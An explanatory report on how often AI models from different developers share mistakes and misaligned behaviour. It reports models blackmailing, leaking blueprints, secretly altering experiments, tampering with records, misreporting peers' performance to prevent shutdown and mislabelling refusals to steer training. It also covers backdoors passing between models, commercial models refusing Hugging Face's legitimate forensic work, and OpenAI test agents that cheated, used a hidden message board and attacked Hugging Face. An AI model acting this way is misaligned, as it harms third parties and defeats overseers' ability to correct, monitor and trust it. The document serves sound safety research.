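Different language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Two different models usually share fewer errors than two copies of one model, but knowing who developed them doesn't reliably predict how many they share. Researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from similarities between the models and how much from some questions being hard for all of them.

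### The component-sharing hypothesis

Developers train language models on much of the same public web text, with similar network designs and refinement methods. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that deployed systems will more often all fail the same people if they share components, such as training data or an underlying model. For example, every employer's screening software might wrongly reject the same job applicant. To test this, they divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

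The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. Bommasani and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all the classifiers learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from different people's records in the same dataset. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, but the classifiers with shared records generally made more of their errors on the same people. There were exceptions, and the difference faded as the datasets grew.

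Experiments gave mixed support to the hypothesis that classifiers sharing a model tend to fail together. In one, classifiers had to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some were built on CLIP, a large model already trained on a wide range of images, while others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. The second group failed together most, contrary to the hypothesis. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of the celebrity collection, which CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid. The results of a similar experiment with text fitted the hypothesis better, and classifiers that left the shared model unchanged failed together most.

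Even so, several ministries that each trained a model on the same national records might gain less independence than they expected.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly with data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed one-third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

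Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a shared developer raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, and the rate was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5.

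Some pairs of models made similar mistakes for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An institution would have gained almost no diversity by buying both models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Their measure builds on error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

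error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agreed on 91% instead, their error consistency would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

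If this trend continues, better models will fail less often, but their remaining failures will coincide more.

### Correlated forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, and all three models overestimated the chance of a yes. Some of the answers had probably appeared in the models' training data, but removing the 27% of questions most likely to be affected hardly changed the result.

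Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". That is probably too strong, because each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, and sharing the same outcome is enough to make the errors rise and fall together. If two forecasters knew nothing and picked unrelated numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and half the questions resolved yes, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the comparison is only fair if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

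### Does choosing a different model help?

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), compares copies of one model with different models. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, traded in a simulated prediction market. Instead of asking about future events, each question offered a true answer and a false one from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which by the effective-number formula makes the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, and a market of forty agents did no better.

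When Begin and colleagues ran small models from four developers separately, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Using different models therefore helped, but adding more agents would soon stop helping.

They traced much of the similarity between copies to preference optimization, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. This stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one size of Tulu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in another. The copies seem to converge on one favoured answer. This doesn't show that preference training makes different developers' models more alike, though Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

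In one experiment with newer models, two models from different families made errors that were more alike than those of two models from the same family. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same evidence on 300 claims. For each claim, the models judged whether the evidence supported it, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

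| Pair of models | Same family? | Error consistency | Same wrong verdict when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B | No | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 9B and Qwen 27B | Yes | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 27B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.52 | 109 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Gemma 31B | No | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Gemma 31B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.51 | 104 of 132 |
| Qwen 9B and Nemotron 30B | No | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

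Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B both tended to answer that the evidence was insufficient. For example, one claim said that two named men had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence confirmed the jail sentence but didn't name the men. Qwen 9B accepted the claim, while the two larger models answered that the evidence was insufficient. Their answer was defensible, because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. Some of what the table counts as shared errors may therefore be cases where both models followed the instruction more strictly than the human fact-checkers did. The researchers developed their prompt with Qwen 9B, so a prompt written for the larger models might have changed the result. They also used compressed versions of the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

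Qwen 9B and Nemotron have the lowest score in the table partly because they differ so much in accuracy. Qwen 9B was right on 186 claims and Nemotron on only 99, so they could not have failed on all the same claims, and their highest possible score was below 0.5. An institution can always find a model with different errors by choosing a less accurate one, but that difference rarely justifies buying it.

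In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than the developer's name. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. Compression programs exploit repeated patterns, so texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. They adjusted for how often each character code appeared, then checked how often the 703 possible pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests.

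Pairs of models with fewer shared patterns tended to fail together less, even after controlling for accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The association was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22, but it was in the same direction on all ten tests. On a scale where 0 is chance, joint failure fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared patterns to 0.086 among those with the fewest. It barely changed with similarity in meaning, from 0.141 for the most similar pairs to 0.139 for the least similar. Measuring shared patterns might help an institution choose between models, but even the pairs with the fewest failed together more than chance predicted.

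### When one model judges another

Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another's answers. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the checker is likely to mark it as correct.

Kim and colleagues used each model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it counted shared errors as correct. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. Each judge also underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A judge that is reliable for one model may be too generous to another, so evaluators should test each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers.

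In the experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a larger Llama model right on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. So the bias remains even if judges don't score their own company's models. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing what it can do.

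Similarity also seems to limit what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where its mistakes differed from the smaller model's.

Pavlíček and colleagues had some models propose quotations for or against a claim, and had an auditor model judge what each quotation established without knowing which side had proposed it. They tried auditors from two model families. On claims that Qwen 27B had got wrong on its own, the procedure reached 52 verdicts with Qwen 27B as auditor, and 24 were wrong. With Gemma 31B as auditor, it reached 59 verdicts, and 32 were wrong. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that switching to Gemma helped.

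Qwen 9B, a smaller model from the same family that gave verdicts more readily, was the auditor that helped Qwen 27B most. Replacing Qwen 27B's own verdicts with the procedure's raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 186. Qwen 9B alone also got 186 right, in much less time. For ordinary accuracy, choosing the right single model can be better than adding a second one.

Human reviewers can provide the independence that models lack if they form their own view before reading the model's answer. Spiro checked whether Metaculus forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and found no significant effect across 179 questions that were open before and after the launch. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, so busy officials might defer to models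 more readily.

### How much agreement should one expect?

Any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement we should expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of this baseline can determine the result. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues, so he is partly challenging his own earlier work.

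Some questions are harder than others. As Eckhardt and Lee showed for software, uneven difficulty makes separately built systems fail together more often than we would expect from their error rates alone. Comparing models against a baseline based only on accuracy therefore makes them look more alike than they are.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. They also gave each answer option its own difficulty, so a wrong answer that many models choose counts as hard to avoid, which accounts for much of the agreement that Kim and colleagues had measured. Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty,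 but they found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions and concluded that difficulty wasn't an important explanation.

The new baseline also has a weakness, because it estimates difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, since any question they all failed counted as hard. The correlation reappeared when Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. They conclude that there is some monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered by origin more than by accuracy or strengths in particular subjects. On HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to work.

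Tieman and Markou's measure accounts for some wrong answers being tempting, but not for some questions being harder than others. Accounting for both might also reduce their figures.

For an institution deciding whether to rely on two models, the raw rate of joint failure matters most, because when both models fail on a case, the institution has no working backup, whatever the cause. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. If a case is hard for every model, switching models won't help, and the institution needs a person, a fixed rule or better information. If it is hard only for models with a common origin, a model with a different origin may solve it.

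Some researchers worry about the opposite problem, called multiplicity, in which equally accurate models treat the same person differently. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested language models for both problems and found some support for each, with neither dominant. Models can also agree because they are correct. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been wrongly excluded, but others may have been unsuited to the job.

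### Shared mistakes and shared goals

All of these studies measure mistakes, which limits what they can show about misalignment. Two models could get the same exam questions wrong but have quite different goals. They could also share few errors but both hide failed work, because each developer's training happened to reward hiding it.

The results are more relevant to detecting misaligned behaviour than to whether different models share it. If a misaligned model makes a false statement on purpose, a checker that would make the same statement by mistake is unlikely to flag it. But a checker can detect a forbidden command or a payment above the limit without knowing more than the model it checks. To find out whether different models share misaligned behaviour, researchers have to give them an opportunity to misbehave and compare what they do.

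## Do different models share misaligned behaviour?

Separately trained models share some misaligned behaviour. In several tests, models from most of the leading developers misbehaved in the same situation, though at very different rates. A few other failures have appeared almost entirely in one developer's models. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly misalignment in one developer's models correlates with misalignment in another's.

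### The blackmail tests of 2025

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) compared 16 models from several developers. Each model managed the email of a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that day and that he was having an affair. In another, a supposed competitor asked for confidential military blueprints.

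Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's new direction conflicted with what the model had been told to do, such as serve American interests. It ran each version 100 times per model and never told a model to do harm. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

| Model (developer) | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Espionage: goal conflict only |
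|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 9% | 0% | 76% |

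When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, the only misbehaviour was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. In the other cases, a model's developer was a poor predictor of how it would behave. GPT-4.1 behaved more like Gemini 2.5 Pro than like GPT-4o in two of the three versions. A low blackmail rate also didn't mean that a model was safe in other ways, since Qwen3-235B rarely blackmailed anyone but leaked the blueprints in 76% of runs.

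These rates can show how a shared trigger makes models fail in the same cases, much as difficult inputs do for software. Suppose, for illustration, that 97% of a model's work involves no threat or conflict, that each version in the table makes up 1%, and that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 act independently within each version. Claude Opus 4 would misbehave in 2.4% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 1.8%. If their failures were independent overall, both would misbehave in about 0.04% of cases. Instead, both would misbehave in 1.3%, about 31 times as many, because all their failures fall in the same rare situations. GPT-4.1 would misbehave in more than half of the cases where Claude Opus 4 did.

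The main objection to these tests is that they were artificial. Anthropic wrote the emails to imply that harm was the model's only way to protect its goal, and adjusted them until two of its own models misbehaved. It called another scenario, in which the model could let the executive die, "extremely contrived". Even so, seven of the ten models with reported results in that scenario let him die in more than half of the runs.

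Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Anthropic warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of the blackmail rate in real offices. It is a weaker objection to the comparison between models, because Anthropic hadn't tuned the scenario to other companies' models, and most of them blackmailed too.

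### What the 2026 models did

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against blackmail in its original scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In one scenario, the model worked on a research project at an AI company that had overruled the model's objections to an experiment on another model. In another, the founder of a failing startup wanted help hiding a payment to himself. For ten of the models, the table shows how many of 20 runs went wrong.

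| Model | Secretly altered the experiment | Openly intervened without permission | Tampered with financial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
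| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Every model that Lynch and colleagues tested in the research scenario sometimes overrode its instructions, but nearly all the cases of secrecy involved Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that tampered with records were mostly obeying a dishonest user. If a corrupt official gave DeepSeek V4 such orders, Grok 4.3 would be nearly useless as a second opinion, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 might well refuse.

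Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers. They developed the scenarios against particular models, so others may have equivalent weaknesses that nobody has looked for. With only 20 runs per model, a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate as high as 16%, by the 95% interval they used. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked that it might be in a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs.

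### Possible shared causes

Anthropic's researchers blame the blackmail on their models' training text, specifically "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic also says that its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better (company statements quoted in Gulf News, *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*).

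Developers train on much of the same public web, so they could all be giving their models the same bad examples of how AI behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of such examples, in which models with 6.9 billion weights were pretrained on different amounts of text about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Shared training data can't fully explain how models behave, though. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 presumably learned from many of the same stories, but when they faced only the threat of replacement, the blackmail rate was 86% for Opus 4 and 1% for Sonnet 3.7.

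Reinforcement learning may be another shared cause. Developers reward models for passing automatic checks, such as software tests or another model's verdict. These checks are imperfect, so companies that share no data or code could each train a model to make unfinished work look finished. If several companies used the same judge model in training, the link would be more direct, because the judge's preferences could shape all their models. The tests described above don't isolate either effect.

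Developers may also rely on similar methods to prevent misalignment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different methods fail under the same conditions. Its analysis is theoretical and covers only a sample of methods, but it sensibly recommends favouring research on methods whose failures are least correlated with those of the leading ones.

However, developers start from different base models (the models produced by pre-training) and make different choices in post-training. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed specifications of how their models should behave, while Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. Developers' priorities also change. In August 2025, nearly all models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts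 to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a later retest by the research organization FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics, while Gemini had got worse.

### A trait passed on through numbers

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that such text can pass on a trait even if it seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

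- Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
- They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
- They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and the student never sees the instruction about owls.
- They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

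Cloud and colleagues found this effect only when the teacher and student had the same base model. As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their explanation, if both models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher in other respects. There is no reason to expect a student with different starting weights to move the same way.

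Two later experiments gave similar results. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between the model families OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that the effect isn't limited to preferences. A Qwen model's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 59.8%, in the best version, after training on unrelated answers from a copy that had learned the skill. A model from another family, Nemotron, didn't improve after similar training, scoring 9.8% before and 9.5% after. *Beyond Owls* also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

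However, Tang and colleagues found that a different base model weakens the effect but doesn't always prevent it. They used small models, mostly with 160 million weights, and counted a transfer when a student's preference for the animal was stronger than any control student's. Transfer occurred in 97% of runs when the teacher and student were the same model, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, transfer occurred in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

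A different base model gave much less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues tested 30 pairs of different models this way, and the preference passed to the student in 26. In 13 pairs, the teacher had more effect than one that shared the student's base model. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal names, so this training was more closely related to the trait than lists of numbers are. Outsiders can rarely see a closed model's full probabilities, so the danger is probably greatest within a single company, or when a developer trains a student on a model whose weights are public.

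Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found no transfer when they retrained all the weights. But Feng and colleagues did find transfer with full retraining when they used far more data, and Tang and colleagues also observed it.

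Nief and colleagues also found that a student's trait can depend on its opening instructions, a finding that matters more for safety testing. They fine-tuned one student with Qwen's standard opening instructions in place. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with those instructions and 12.9% without them, close to the original model's 8.9%. A tester who used slightly different instructions could have missed the trait.

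Given these experiments, anyone buying AI systems for diversity should ask which base model each supplier started from and whose outputs it trained on. Suppose a government buys fraud detection from one company and an auditing system from another, and both companies built their products on the same open-weight model. If one system learned from text the other wrote, it could pick up a hidden trait from it, even if the text had been carefully filtered. Tang and colleagues tested only harmless preferences, for animals, trees and colours, so it is uncertain how well their figures apply to dangerous goals.

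### How models treat other models

A second AI system adds little safety if it protects the first. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models routine tasks, such as grading another AI agent's work, that would lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight, from developers including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, sometimes protected the other agent by misreporting its performance, interfering with its shutdown or preserving its weights. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. The models had no instruction to protect the other agent, only information about how it had behaved towards them in the past, and they protected cooperative agents most.

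Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause may be a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on five of the models, is evidence against solidarity. Models protected a human employee who would be fired for a low grade about as much as they protected an AI agent. This is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that the models are lenient rather than allied with each other, but leniency would still make them poor inspectors.

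The replication also found that models protect cooperative agents more, but it did not reproduce how often they do so. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When Potter and colleagues repeated their own test of that model with the same setup, they also got different results. Google may have changed the model between tests, in which case a customer's safety tests could go out of date without anyone telling the customer.

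Lynch and colleagues found a clearer difference between developers. They asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to maintain a system for spying on citizens. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models learned that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases. The rates for other developers' models were much lower, at 14.4% for Kimi K2.6, 12.2% for DeepSeek V4, 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

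What the Claude judges were told about how the label would be used clearly affected their answers. Claude Opus 4.8 mislabelled 74.4% of cases in this version, but only 3.3% when Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence so that the correct label would encourage refusals. A stricter definition of compliance cut the Claude judges' error rates to between 7% and 23%, partly because several of them then declined to give a label.

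Many people would sympathize with these refusals, and Lynch and colleagues chose the transcripts because they involved values that Claude models tend to defend. The experiment therefore can't show whether the judges were protecting a related model or a value they shared with it. The effect on an institution is similar either way, because if a model breaks a rule over a value its developer trained into it, a checker from the same developer may share that value and excuse the violation.

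This is the best evidence here for using a checker from another developer. In the earlier calculation with two equally risky systems, adding the second lowered the risk only if it would stop a misaligned partner more than half the time. Taken at face value, these results put Claude Sonnet 4.6, which mislabelled 82% of these cases, well below that threshold and GPT-5.5 well above it. But Potter and colleagues' results suggest that a checker from another developer could still be too lenient when an honest report would lead to a shutdown.

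### What a measurement would need

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) comes closest to measuring correlated misalignment. It compares many models on 37 kinds of behaviour and finds that models that do well on some tend to do well on others. This correlation is between behaviours, so it doesn't show whether two developers' models misbehave in the same situations. It may only mean that developers train for several kinds of good behaviour at once.

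To measure failure correlation, researchers would have to run every model through the same scenarios and record which ones misbehave in each. Detecting a large correlation wouldn't require an enormous number of scenarios. If two models each misbehave in 1% of scenarios and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both would misbehave in about five of a thousand scenarios, whereas even one joint failure would be unlikely if their failures were independent.

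Choosing the scenarios is harder. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to create fixed, shared versions that don't favour any developer's models. The scenarios would also have to resemble the work an institution plans to hand over, because two models can both misbehave under one kind of pressure and differ completely under another, as they did in the 2025 results. Post-training may also complicate the comparison. In the replication of Potter and colleagues' study, one small OLMo model misbehaved at about the same overall rate across stages of post-training, but it less often tried to preserve another agent's weights and more often pretended to obey. Two developers' models could therefore have the same underlying tendency to misbehave but look different on any test that measures only one form of misbehaviour.

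## Who caught the misbehaving agents of 2026?

Outsiders caught some of the misbehaving agents of 2026 and developers caught others, often late. In the best-documented case, the victim noticed the attack within days but couldn't tell whose AI was behind it. The developer had records that could have shown this. It had also seen warnings for weeks but hadn't connected them with the attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

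In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

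Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages for each other on a server that OpenAI provided for installing software. A joint report by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board by 13 July. They had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

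Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think most of them instead hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how an automated scorer worked. These agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have run that check.

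On either account, this was misalignment and not an honest mistake. The instructions had ruled out other ways of getting the answer, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published a detailed account of what it noticed before and after the attack.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
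|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The behaviour continued in later runs |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The software server had collapsed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
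| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognized its own agents |

The June alert came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the July agents came from new runs on a rebuilt server. The more serious failure was that people at OpenAI knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp its significance. They treated the problem as a security hole and closed it. The agents still tended to look for a channel, and had found a new one by 8 July.

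The delay may also have made the model worse. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board. Its later review of the records found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication had risen sharply over one of the training runs. If training rewards misbehaviour and nobody notices, every later instance of the model may inherit it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitoring, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. But OpenAI made this estimate knowing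 what to look for, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

### What Hugging Face could and couldn't see

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that language models sorted through its security data and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. About 58 hours passed between the first leak from its production systems, early on 11 July, and the last agent action that Hugging Face could recover. Most of the attack happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

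Luck also helped stop the agents. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect an outside process ended the runs. Activity had therefore already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI contacted it again, to ask it to cancel some exposed credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software server in its own investigation.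 Each company had part of the evidence, and they did not combine it until nine days after the first break-in.

The case is good evidence for having an independent organization that watches its own systems, but weaker evidence for having a different model, because the disclosure doesn't name the models that sorted the alerts. The choice of model did matter in the next stage. Hugging Face wanted AI help reconstructing more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the leading commercial models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished the work in hours rather than the usual days.

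Those refusals were a kind of common-cause failure that the earlier tests of shared mistakes didn't cover. The providers had similar rules about dangerous cyber requests, so switching between them helped little. METR and Redwood's investigators had the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off its cyber filters for them.

### Did any of the agents raise an alarm?

No agent is known to have warned a human. Wijk and colleagues used AI to search about 1,300 transcripts for attempts to do so, and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided reporting wasn't their task, while others saw no obvious way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

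Some agents objected. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

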